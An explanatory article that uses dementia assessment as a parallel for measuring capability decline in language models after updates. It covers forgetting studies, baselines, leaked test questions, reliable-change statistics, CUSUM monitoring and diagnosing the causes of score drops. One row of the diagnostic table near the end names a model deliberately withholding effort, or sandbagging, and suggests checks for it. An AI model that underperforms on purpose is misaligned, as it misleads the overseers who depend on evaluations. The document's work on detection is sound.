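The psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice test about what to do in everyday situations. It rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts alone, and was lower at 50% junk than at 0%, so it is a poor measure of how much junk a model was trained on. Some traits that people usually welcome, such as openness, also rose. A test of knowledge would miss these changes in behaviour, or drift.

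The loss of reasoning may also be partly drift. In 84% of its failures, the damaged model answered without any reasoning. When the researchers asked it to criticise and correct its own answers, it made more mistakes. Six rounds of criticism from a stronger model reduced the skipped reasoning to about its original level, but the stronger model may have supplied some of the missing reasoning itself.

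Further training only partly reversed the decline. Training on junk data had lowered the model's score on the science questions by 20 points. The researchers then trained it on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, but its best score was still 17.3 points below the original model's.

Xing and colleagues conclude that developers should give models routine "cognitive health checks" while they are in use and still being updated. Their results show why such a check needs a control as well as a baseline. The model trained on pure junk lost 20 points, but the control, trained on long, unpopular posts, also lost about five. A developer who compared only the junk-trained model with the original would have attributed all 20 points to the junk.

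### Two thousand edits

In sequential editing, the same model goes through every round, unlike in the brain rot experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100. After each round they checked whether the edits had worked and gave the model a set of general language tests. Editing success and test scores were stable in the early rounds, fell rapidly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

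To find out why, the researchers split each block of weights they studied into channels, each of which turns one pattern of input into one pattern of output. They then ranked the channels by strength. The strongest ones, which made up 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 63% of the model's original performance. Random changes of a fixed size did far more harm in these channels than in the weak ones.

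The edits gradually turned the strong channels away from their original directions, until they were nearly at right angles to those directions by round 20. Removing the part of each edit that touched these channels kept models usable for much longer, which supports the explanation. Test scores did not fall gradually along with the internal damage. A rate of decline calculated from the first ten rounds would have been close to zero.

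### Losses behind a steady average

Ordinary fine-tuning usually does less harm, and its losses are easier to miss. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks, including science questions and arithmetic word problems. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. The model went from right to wrong on 3.56% of the questions and from wrong to right on 3.61%. With 512 questions per task, that is about 73 answers lost and 74 gained.

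Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of previously correct answers that are still correct. New correct answers don't count towards retention, so they can't offset lost ones. The model had probably scored some of the lost answers only slightly above an alternative, so any small change in the weights could have flipped them.

Good average scores can also hide the loss of a whole ability. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material and tested them on a wide range of abilities. After legal training, the largest Qwen model improved by 0.4% on a hard knowledge exam and by 0.7% on following instructions, but its performance across different languages fell by 16.4%. This makes the invented insurance model, which lost its Portuguese while improving at everything else, a plausible example.

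### False answers first, broken sentences later

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tracked the order in which failures appeared. The researchers continued pre-training four Qwen models on texts about 52 well-known facts, written in the style of news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia articles. Some texts gave a plausible but false answer, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

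When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed. The models had replaced right answers with wrong ones, so a check for hesitant or confused answers would have found little.

The researchers also asked the models to justify the false answers. Up to about 300 training steps, the justifications were fluent and coherent, such as an explanation that helium has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their justifications had broken down into loops and fragments. The text was most likely to mislead people while it was still coherent, so an evaluator who waited for gibberish would have missed that stage.

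This order may not hold for other kinds of training. The texts restated the same few facts thousands of times, which could itself teach a model to repeat. A more varied set of false texts might corrupt the model's facts without damaging its sentences.

### What could replace the year

Doctors can report a dementia patient's decline as a loss per year because time passes at the same speed for every patient. A model doesn't change between updates, so its loss per year would depend mostly on how often the developer trains it. Several other units could replace the year.

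The simplest is the number of updates. It is easy to count and suits a schedule of tests. It predicts that similar updates do similar harm, which the 20 rounds of editing contradict. Updates that look alike on paper can also differ enormously. Cho and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen model one update with the same 1,024 examples and 64 training steps, and changed only the learning rate:

| Learning rate, compared with the lowest | Change on the new task | Average change on unrelated tasks | Worst change on an unrelated task | Retention |
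|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | +12.0 points | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 3× | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 10× | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 30× | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 100× | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

These figures are averages of two runs, and the result for the new task at the 3× rate varied a lot between them. Still, one update lowered performance by between 0.1 and 28 points.

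The order of the updates also matters. In Schessl (2026), *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, applying a set of edits all at once produced different weights from applying them one after another, and the difference was 61% to 71% of the total size of the edits. Two models can therefore receive the same edits and end up in different states.

Training tokens measure exposure more finely than updates do. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a formula in which the loss on the original kind of text rises as a power of the number of fine-tuning tokens and also depends on model size. But the formula needs a separate fit for each type of text. The content of the tokens matters at least as much as their number. The copies of Llama in the brain rot experiment were trained on the same number of tokens, but their reasoning scores ended up 15 points apart.

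*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) found that forgetting was almost a linear function of the loss on the new data, and concluded that developers could not avoid it by stopping early or training fewer weights. The table above doesn't fit that conclusion, because the lowest learning rate produced both the largest gain on the new task and the smallest decline elsewhere. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), which mostly used very small models, also found that forgetting is avoidable if the model has enough capacity and training keeps the model's predictions on the original kind of text from drifting.

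The distance that the weights have moved from the original model seems a more natural unit, since the curvature term grows with the square of that distance. But the harm also depends on the direction in which they moved. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) writes the harm as half the squared distance, times the average curvature, times an alignment factor that averages 1 for random directions. In the example with two weights, that factor is 1.9 for the harmful update and 0.1 for the harmless one. A developer can measure the distance easily, but needs data from the old tasks to calculate the alignment.

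Different kinds of loss also happen at different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial language and then continued training them on texts that used only some of its grammar rules. The networks soon stopped producing the dropped rules, but lost the ability to interpret them only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model that learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

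The time until the networks stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until they could no longer interpret it was inversely proportional to its square. With a learning rate ten times lower, the networks would take ten times as many steps to stop using the rule and 100 times as many to lose the ability to interpret it. A unit of training time that correctly adjusts for the learning rate in one case would therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in the other.

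Developers can also measure how far the model's answers have moved, instead of its weights. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original model's probability for each possible answer and q is the updated model's, then:

KL = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

The KL divergence is zero if the original and updated models give every answer the same probability. If the original gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the updated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

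*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several of these measures in a small image-recognition network. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In a language model with three billion weights, KL divergence accounted for 71%. It is therefore the best candidate so far for a general unit, and a developer can calculate it from the new data alone.

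Later results are less consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence went with more forgetting on one set of training data but often with less forgetting on another, though each comparison had only six models. In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting also fell as divergence rose, but the method gave less weight to training that had moved the model further, so the divergence measured before that adjustment did not describe the model people would use.

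The link is much firmer when developers measure the divergence on the old task. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the original model's predictions matched the old data exactly, the average KL divergence equals the rise in loss. *TMS* (2026) proves that a test score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the average of √(2 × KL) over the test questions. If the divergence is 0.005 on every question, the score can change by at most 10 percentage points, but at 0.5 the limit is 100 points, which is the score's full range. Developers who have the old test questions can instead score the model on them directly.

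None of these units works as well as the year does for tracking dementia, but the number of updates is good enough for deciding when to test, provided the developer also records the data, learning rate and method. The developer can then use the rate of decline from past updates as a first guess for later ones made in the same way, but shouldn't apply it to updates made with a different recipe, even for the same model.

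### Steady, sudden or uneven

The same decline can look steady or sudden depending on how many answers go into the score. In *Layer of Truth*, the models typically favored the true answer for a long time and then switched quickly to the false one. If the switches happen at different times for different facts, the average over all 52 facts can still fall smoothly, as it can for a group of patients who reach their turning points at different times. An evaluator could mistake that smooth fall for a general weakening.

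Some averages also drop suddenly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes edited models that gradually lose earlier edits and other abilities, then abruptly stop working altogether. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of edits to models that can read pictures had already dropped sharply by 50 edits. The editing methods' accuracy then stayed within a narrow range up to 200 edits, but at 250 it fell to almost zero for two of the methods in both versions of one model.

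Some evidence suggests that losses follow an order when the training stays the same. Luo and colleagues' networks always stopped using the most local grammar rules first, those governing neighbouring symbols, and the highest-level rules last. They had also learned the local rules first, so the losses did not reverse the order of learning. In *Layer of Truth*, many of the same questions were among the most or least resistant across model sizes, learning rates and shares of false text. But all those models belonged to one family and trained on the same facts.

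The order does not always hold when the training or the model changes. Cho and colleagues found that an update on medical questions raised one model's arithmetic score by about six points, while an update on judging opinions in Chinese posts raised it by about one. Churina and colleagues found that false texts damaged common-sense reasoning but improved formal logic in their seven-billion-weight model. The three-billion-weight version did not improve in formal logic. In CapTrack, the pattern of losses differed between model families and had no consistent link with size. Training on people's preferences also restored some of what instruction training had removed.

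Separate ratings for each ability, like those suggested for the insurance company, therefore describe these losses better than a single overall stage. Thede and colleagues grade each ability by how far it has fallen from the original model: less than 1% counts as no loss, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and more than 20% as catastrophic. On this scale, the 80-billion-weight model trained on legal texts would have no loss in knowledge and a major loss across languages.

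## Measuring change against a baseline

Measuring a decline in ability requires an earlier score for comparison, and the difference between the two scores has to be larger than chance would produce. Few people take an IQ test while they are well, so doctors rarely have an earlier score and instead estimate it from the skills that dementia tends to spare longest.

### Estimating ability before the illness

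David Wechsler, who created the best-known IQ tests for adults, proposed such an estimate in 1944. *Prediction of Memory and Language Performance in Normal Elderly Canadians* (Carswell, 1999) describes how he separated "Hold" tests, such as general knowledge, from "Don't Hold" tests, such as repeating digits. Age and brain damage had less effect on the Hold tests, so a much lower score on the Don't Hold tests suggested decline. The method did not detect decline very well in patients, but psychologists kept the idea and looked for a skill that declined less.

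In 1975 Nelson and McKenna noticed that elderly people with dementia could still read words aloud fairly well. This led to the National Adult Reading Test (NART), in which people pronounce 50 English words with irregular spellings. Nobody can work out how to say a word like "colonel" from its letters, so a person who says it correctly must have learned it earlier. People with higher IQs tend to know more of these words, so a formula can convert the number of errors into an estimate of a person's IQ before dementia.

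If the estimate is 115 and the patient now scores 95, the loss is 20 points. But if the illness has also damaged the patient's reading, the estimate might come out at 105, and the loss would look like only 10.

*Reading ability as an estimator of premorbid intelligence* (Schmand, Geerlings and colleagues, 1998) measured this error with a Dutch version of the test. The study followed 197 people who were normal at the start but scored 23 or less on the MMSE six years later, and 117 who stayed healthy. The estimates were very stable in the healthy group. Among those who declined, the estimates fell by about 3 IQ points in people with mild or no dementia and by up to 15 in people with moderate or severe dementia. The paper offers a formula that corrects the estimate using the patient's MMSE score, but the estimate of past ability then depends partly on a test of present ability.

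*Progressive decline in NART score with increasing dementia severity* (2000) tested 78 people with Alzheimer's disease at four annual assessments. Their reading scores fell, and the size of the decline depended on their initial MMSE score.

Other evidence favours the reading test. *Pronunciation of irregular words is preserved in dementia, validating premorbid IQ estimation* (2004) studied people who had taken an IQ test at age 11. At about 80, their reading scores correlated with their childhood IQ about equally well in those with dementia (0.63) and those without (0.60). The two groups also had similar average reading scores after adjusting for childhood IQ. This is strong evidence because it uses a real earlier score, but the study covers only mild to moderate dementia and could easily miss a drop of 3 points.

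A correlation between reading and current severity is harder to interpret. O'Carroll, Prentice and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between NART and MMSE scores in 68 patients, which could mean that reading gets worse with the disease. But Starr and Lonie (2008), in *Estimated pre-morbid IQ effects on cognitive and functional outcomes in Alzheimer disease*, point out that people with a higher earlier IQ also score better on the MMSE, whether or not they have dementia, so the correlation could appear even if the disease never affected reading. Studies that retest the same people avoid this problem, and several of them found a significant decline in reading, according to *Irregular word reading as a marker of semantic decline in Alzheimer's disease*.

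Doctors can also estimate earlier IQ from a person's education and occupation, which the disease cannot change, but these estimates are imprecise. Carswell cites formulas based on such facts that accounted for 54% of the variation in overall IQ on one version of Wechsler's test, but only 36% on the next. Using the patient's best current result as the baseline tends to overestimate earlier IQ, whereas a reading score that has slipped underestimates it. IQ is roughly an average over several subtests, so the highest subtest score is usually above it, even in a healthy person.

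### Retesting a saved checkpoint

A developer who kept the original checkpoint can still measure its ability directly instead of estimating it, even with tests that didn't exist when the model was new. If users in Lisbon complain about an update, the developer can write 1,000 questions in Portuguese and run both versions on them.

A model's answers may vary slightly between runs even when its weights are identical. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-weight Llama model twice on 25,282 questions with the same command. On the second run, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because rounding errors accumulate differently from run to run. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the score moved by 0.02 percentage points. On a different type of chip, 2.7% of the answers changed and the score moved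 by 0.14 points.

An evaluator should therefore run both versions on the same hardware and software instead of comparing a new result with a published one. A customer who has only old test results can't do this.

### Practice effects and leaked questions

People often do better the second time they take a test, because they know what to expect and may remember some of the answers. *Practice Effect of Repeated Cognitive Tests Among Older Adults* reports on 502 people who took a set of tests twice. Their average total score rose from 102.7 to 106.6 and their average immediate memory score rose from 101.6 to 109.2, while their spatial scores hardly changed. If a patient's total stays the same when others gain about four points, the patient may have lost about four points of ability.

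People with dementia benefit less from practice. In *Practice effect and test–retest reliability of the Wechsler Memory Scale-Fourth Edition*, 56 people with dementia took a memory test twice, two weeks apart. Their scores on most parts of the test did not clearly improve, though people with mild dementia did improve on some.

Nation, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Neuropsychological Decline Improves Prediction of Dementia Beyond Alzheimer's Disease Biomarker*, used the missing gain as a sign of decline. From 294 people who stayed healthy, they worked out what score to expect a year after the first test. For a test in which people hear a list of words five times and recall as many as they can each time, the formula was:

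expected total after a year = 13.2 + 0.72 × first total

Someone who recalls 30 words on a first test should recall about 35 a year later, and someone who recalls 60 should recall about 56. Unusually high and low scores are partly due to luck, which rarely repeats, so later scores tend to be closer to the average (regression to the mean). A person who recalls 30 words both times is therefore about five words below expectation, even though the score hasn't fallen.

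Nation and colleagues calculated such shortfalls for memory, attention and language in 1,074 people without dementia and averaged them. Each standard unit of average shortfall was associated with about 2.8 times the risk of later dementia, after adjusting for age, education, a risk gene and whether the person already had mild cognitive impairment.

Clinics can also switch to an alternate form, a version of the test with different questions of similar difficulty. People can't reuse answers they remember from the first form, but they still get used to the type of task. If the second form is slightly harder than the first, the resulting drop in scores will look like decline.

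Answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, so a model can take the same test repeatedly without improving from practice. But its score becomes inflated if the questions and answers leak into its training data. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, note that developers increasingly train models on text from the models' own use. Even a private test could leak this way if an evaluator sends it through the public service.

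Doctors can subtract the average practice gain of healthy people from a patient's retest score, but developers can't make a similar correction for leaked test questions. One leak might add 20 points to a model's score and another nothing, depending on which questions got into the training data and how often. The developer therefore has to keep the questions private or write new ones after collecting the training data.

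The developer can check whether new questions are harder or easier than the old ones by giving them to the original checkpoint. Suppose the original and updated versions of a model both score 80 on the old test, but on new questions the original scores 78 and the updated version scores 70. The new questions are slightly harder, but the updated version is eight points behind the original, and leaked answers to the old test probably hid that loss.

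A score can also be inflated without a leak. If a developer trains ten candidate updates and releases the one with the best score, that candidate probably had some luck on those questions. A fair estimate requires questions that weren't used to choose the update.

### Floors and ceilings

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25%. If the original model scored 27%, the test could show a loss of only about two percentage points, even if an update destroyed the ability completely. A test that is too easy has a ceiling instead, as the MMSE does for people early in the disease.

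Questions on which a model always gets the same result make a test longer but do little to help detect a change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with a little randomness, on a set of 12,032 questions. It got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. They suggest dropping such questions when checking whether a model still works after compression, which stores its numbers less precisely. In two trials, the remaining questions accounted for 86% and 89% of the answers that compression had changed.

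Dropping stable questions is riskier for a retrained model. Usama and Qadir taught a model to file science and technology news under business. The update also changed 20.5% of its answers to unrelated questions, counting only answers that had been almost perfectly stable when they reran the old model. An evaluator who had dropped every stable question would have missed many of these changes.

### How large a fall has to be

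A patient's score varies from day to day even if their ability stays the same. Clinicians use the reliable change index to judge whether a difference is larger than this variation would explain. *Cognitive Rehabilitation for Neurocognitive Late Effects in Adult Survivors*, a study of people who had leukaemia as children, uses the standard version:

error of one score = standard deviation × √(1 − r)

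error of a difference = √2 × error of one score

reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ error of a difference

Here r is the test's reliability, measured as the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people. A perfectly reliable test would have an r of 1. If a person's ability hasn't changed, the index will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

For an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, the standard error is 3.35 points for one score and 4.74 for the difference between two. A drop must exceed 9.3 points (1.96 × 4.74) to count as reliable. A patient could lose 8 points in a year, a serious decline, without reaching that threshold. Even the fastest average loss among the studies of Alzheimer's patients, about 8.6 IQ points a year by the rough conversion, would be below it. With a reliability of 0.79, which the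 study of 502 older adults found for its total score, the threshold would be 19 points.

The formula can also allow for practice effects. *Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis* subtracts a comparison group's average gain from the patient's change. If healthy people gain 3.9 points on average and a patient loses 6, the patient is 9.9 points below expectation, beyond the 9.3-point threshold.

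That study used a cut-off of 1.645 instead of 1.96. On the IQ test above, this lowers the threshold to 7.8 points, so an 8-point loss would count. But 10% rather than 5% of people with no real change would then fall outside the limits.

A patient whose real loss equals the 9.3-point threshold has only an even chance of crossing it, because measurement error makes the observed fall smaller than the real one about half the time. A real loss has to be about 13 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

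The loss has to be larger still when the baseline is estimated. Carswell tested 98 healthy older Canadians and worked out how well other tests predicted their verbal IQ. At that accuracy, verbal IQ would have to fall by about 15 points for a clinician to detect the loss 80% of the time. Because the volunteers were healthy, this figure doesn't allow for an estimated baseline that falls with the disease. If the estimate fell by 3 points, as the Dutch estimate did in mild cases, the real loss would have to be about 18 points.

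### Twenty small losses

A hypothetical model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. It then loses half a percentage point at each of 20 updates, so it ends at 70%. The evaluator has to decide how large a fall should raise an alarm.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for the error of a score and of the difference between two scores. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions:

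error of one score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

error of a difference = √(error of first score² + error of second score²)

For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.26 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is 1.79 points. Multiplying 1.79 by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 3.5 points.

The real loss between each version and the one before is always half a point. If the evaluator compared only consecutive versions, using new questions for every test, about 95% of the comparisons would pass. An occasional alarm would be weak evidence of decline, since a model that had lost nothing would also set one off in about one of every 40 comparisons.

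If the evaluator compares each version with the original, the losses add up. The expected fall is 3.5 points after seven updates and 4 after eight. By then the threshold has risen to about 3.6, because scores closer to 50% have a larger error, so the expected fall first exceeds the threshold at the eighth update. Chance could trigger the alarm several updates earlier or later.

Simulations of medical software show the same problem. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a program that identifies people with a disease. They measured how many ill people it flagged and how many healthy people it cleared. Each proposed update made one of these results worse and improved the other by half as much.

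One approval rule compared each update with the last approved version and allowed either result to be up to five points worse. Both results fell from about 79% to about 72%. When the rule compared updates with the first version instead, both results ended at about 78%. The same kind of slide, which drug researchers call bio-creep, can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last.

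Using only the first version as the baseline can also miss declines that follow an improvement. In another of their simulations, the program started at about 70%, improved for a while, and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing updates only with the poor original let many of the worse versions through, and the program ended at 75%. It ended at 80% when updates had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. This rule also prevented the decline in the first simulation.

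A developer should compare each update with both the original model and the best version since. The best version's score is probably a little too high, because its top ranking was partly luck, so the developer should retest it on new questions before using it as a baseline.

### Comparing answers question by question

The 3.5-point threshold treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. If both versions answer the same questions, the hard ones tend to be hard for both, and much of the random variation cancels out. Kübler and colleagues use a paired test that counts only the questions on which the versions differ. If the new version loses b correct answers and gains c, then:

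change in score = (c − b) ÷ n

error of the change if there is no real loss = √(b + c) ÷ n

In the twenty-update example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers change between right and wrong. The error is then √100 ÷ 1,000, or one percentage point, and the threshold is about two points instead of 3.5. The expected loss reaches two points at the fourth update, when 60 answers have changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, 60 or more of the 100 would be losses about 3% of the time.

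The benefit depends on how many answers change. If 200 changed instead of 100, the threshold would be 2.8 points and the expected loss would reach it at the sixth update.

In one of Kübler and colleagues' experiments, compressing the numbers a model stores while it reads lowered its score from 42.43% to 41.65%. With 25,282 questions, an unpaired comparison can detect only falls of about 0.86 points or more, so it would have missed this one. In the paired test, which compares the answers to each question before and after compression, the probability of so many losses by chance was about 1 in 60,000. In a larger model, a fall of 0.3 points was also statistically significant.

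Even with pairing, comparing each version only with the last can miss a gradual loss. If 30 answers in 1,000 changed at each update, the threshold for detecting a loss would be about 1.1 points, roughly twice the real loss of half a point. Detecting a half-point loss 80% of the time would take more than 9,000 questions.

Questions that come in groups provide less information than the same number of independent questions. For example, a reading test might ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all ten wrong. On one such test, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the estimated standard error about three times as large. An evaluator who ignored the grouping would raise far too many false alarms.

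### Adding up small deviations

A rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, combines the results of successive tests. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), this approach to detecting changes goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. If dₖ is the measured fall from the original model's score after update k, the running total is:

C₀ = 0

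Cₖ = the larger of 0 and (Cₖ₋₁ + dₖ − a)

The evaluator raises an alarm when the total, C, exceeds a limit, h. The allowance, a, stops small chance deviations from building up. C can't fall below zero, so a run of good results can't offset a later loss.

Suppose that after each update the evaluator gives a new set of 1,000 questions to both the original checkpoint and the latest version. New questions keep the same chance error from repeating. If 100 answers differ each time, the error of each measured fall is about one point, and reasonable settings are a = 0.5 and h = 4. Without chance errors, the results would be:

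| Update | Score | Fall from the original | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The CUSUM total passes 4 at the fifth update, one update after the single paired comparison crossed its threshold. However, the single comparison would raise a false alarm about once in 40 updates, compared with about once in 340 for CUSUM with these settings. To make false alarms equally rare, the single comparison would need a threshold of 2.75 points, which the loss would reach at the sixth update.

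The advantage is larger when a model's score drops slightly once and then stays at the lower level. If one update lowers its score by one point, CUSUM will take about eight tests on average to detect the drop, while separate comparisons with the 2.75-point threshold will take about 25.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that, for a given rate of false alarms, no method can detect a change in less than a certain minimum delay. CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become rarer, but it needs a realistic description of how scores vary before and after a change. In the paper, a version based on simple bell curves took 41 tokens to detect when a model began making things up, far longer than the minimum.

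The questions also have to stay comparable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* proposes using such rules on live conversations, where users and their requests may change. If a company's customers start asking harder questions, the score can fall even though the model is the same. Giving the same new questions to the original checkpoint helps distinguish this from a decline in the model, because harder questions would lower the original's score too.

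### Testing many abilities at once

An evaluator who tests 40 abilities after each update will get many false alarms. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a loss, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per update is 64%. Over 20 updates, a model that had lost nothing would produce about 20 false alarms.

Clinicians have the same problem when they give a patient several tests. In *Cognitive Outcomes After Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for the Treatment of Late-Life Depression*, 39 of 153 patients improved reliably on at least one measure, but most individual measures showed no more reliable changes than chance would produce. The exception was a word-learning test, on which 30 of 150 patients improved, too many to attribute to chance, though the treatment may not have been the cause.

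The simplest correction is to divide the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a monitor that tracks several measurements of a model. For 40 abilities with 1,000 questions each, and with 10% of answers changing, the correction would raise the threshold for each ability from about 2 percentage points to 3.2. With 100 questions per ability, the threshold would be about 10 percentage points, so the evaluator would miss many serious losses.

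Comparing several versions with one another creates the same problem. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) tested six models on the same 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about which model is better are justified only after accounting for both the pairing of results and the number of comparisons.

Checking a test's result repeatedly also causes errors. Usama and Qadir simulated an evaluator who wants to confirm that an update changed fewer than 2% of the answers it was supposed to leave alone. The evaluator recalculates the result after every five questions and stops as soon as the update passes. This procedure wrongly approved 33% of updates that had changed exactly 2% of those answers, although it was supposed to approve only 5%. A test designed for repeated checks approved 3.3%.

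Averaging the scores for all the abilities avoids the problem of many tests, but it can hide a severe loss in one of them, as the retraining experiments showed. If one of 40 abilities loses 20 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only half a point.

Evaluators should report the worst single loss along with the average, but the worst of 40 results will usually look bad even if nothing has changed. If each ability is measured with an error of one point, the worst result would show a loss of about 2.2 points on average by chance alone.

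Kübler and colleagues allow for this with what they call a max drop test. They find the ability with the largest loss relative to its error, then simulate many sets of results in which losses and gains are equally likely. If few of the simulated sets contain a loss that large, the real loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

One compressed model in their study shows why both results matter. Its overall score fell by only 0.11 points. A paired test on all the questions together gave a 21% probability of such a result by chance, while the max drop test gave 1.4%. But Kübler and colleagues tested ten variants of that model, so one result this unusual could still be a coincidence.

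A developer can check a suspicious result by writing 1,000 new questions on that one ability and giving them to both checkpoints. Because the new test covers only one ability, the threshold can return to about two points. A doctor who suspects a loss in one area can give the patient another test of it, but can't go back and give the same test before the illness.

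## Finding out why a score fell

The right response to a lower score depends on what caused it. A patient who loses four points on the MMSE may have Alzheimer's disease or a bladder infection, or may have started a new sleeping pill. When a model's score drops, the cause may be a change in its weights, instructions or servers, or in the test.

### Conditions that imitate dementia

Delirium is sudden confusion, mostly in older people, that can be brought on by an infection, an operation, dehydration or a drug. It develops over hours or days, while Alzheimer's develops over years, and it often gets better and worse within the same day. It mainly impairs attention. Someone who can't concentrate on a list of words won't remember it, so a memory test alone can make delirium look like dementia. Doctors therefore ask the family when the trouble began and test attention separately, for example by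 having the patient recite the months backwards.

Depression can also lower scores, because depressed people often concentrate poorly, answer slowly or give up. Some medicines can too, including sleeping pills and older allergy and bladder drugs that block acetylcholine, a chemical the brain uses to form memories. The best check is often to treat the depression or stop the drug, wait, and test again. If the score recovers, dementia was probably not the cause.

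People with dementia are more prone to delirium, and depression can be an early sign of dementia, so finding one of these problems in a patient doesn't rule out another.

### Changing one part at a time

A similar list for models has five main entries:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The weights changed | Run the old and new checkpoints with the same prompts, software and hardware |
| The system that runs the model has a fault | Run the same weights on a separate installation that is known to work |
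| The prompt or answer format changed | Restore the old instructions, and read the answers instead of relying on automatic marking |
| The test changed | Give the current test to the old checkpoint, and mark its old answers again with the current marking program |
| The model is withholding effort | Look for scores below chance, and train a copy briefly on correct answers |

Unlike a doctor, a developer can swap one part and keep everything else the same. Suppose the insurance company whose model fell from 96 to 41 at translating Portuguese had also rewritten the model's instructions. It could test all four combinations, and the results would point to the cause:

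| Weights | Instructions | If the weights are at fault | If the instructions are at fault | If only the combination fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| New | Old | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| Old | New | 95 | 42 | 95 |
| New | New | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The last column is easy to miss because a developer who tested the new weights with the old instructions, and the old weights with the new instructions, would find nothing wrong in either test. A customer without access to the weights can still restore old prompts and regrade old answers.

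### The prime-number test

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the first version of the study, accuracy on one task, deciding whether a number is prime, fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. By their account, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test of primes and 0% on a test of other numbers, without doing any arithmetic. They concluded that the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability.

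The researchers then added as many non-primes as primes, so that giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The June version scored 51%, but the March version scored 84%, which it could not have done by habit alone. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers read the March version's reasoning for eight random numbers. The reasoning was mostly sound, and seven of the eight conclusions were right. However, in one printed answer, for 19,997, the model set out the right steps and then stated that no smaller prime divides the number, without showing any division.

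So the reply was right about the first test, but the March version had some skill that the June version didn't show, partly because the June version followed the request for step-by-step reasoning less often. Showing that the June version had lost the ability would require getting it to write out the steps in some other way and finding that it still failed.

In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which make the code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running if they are left in. An evaluator can remove the marks, run the programs again, and see how much of the loss remains.

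### Faults in the system that runs the model

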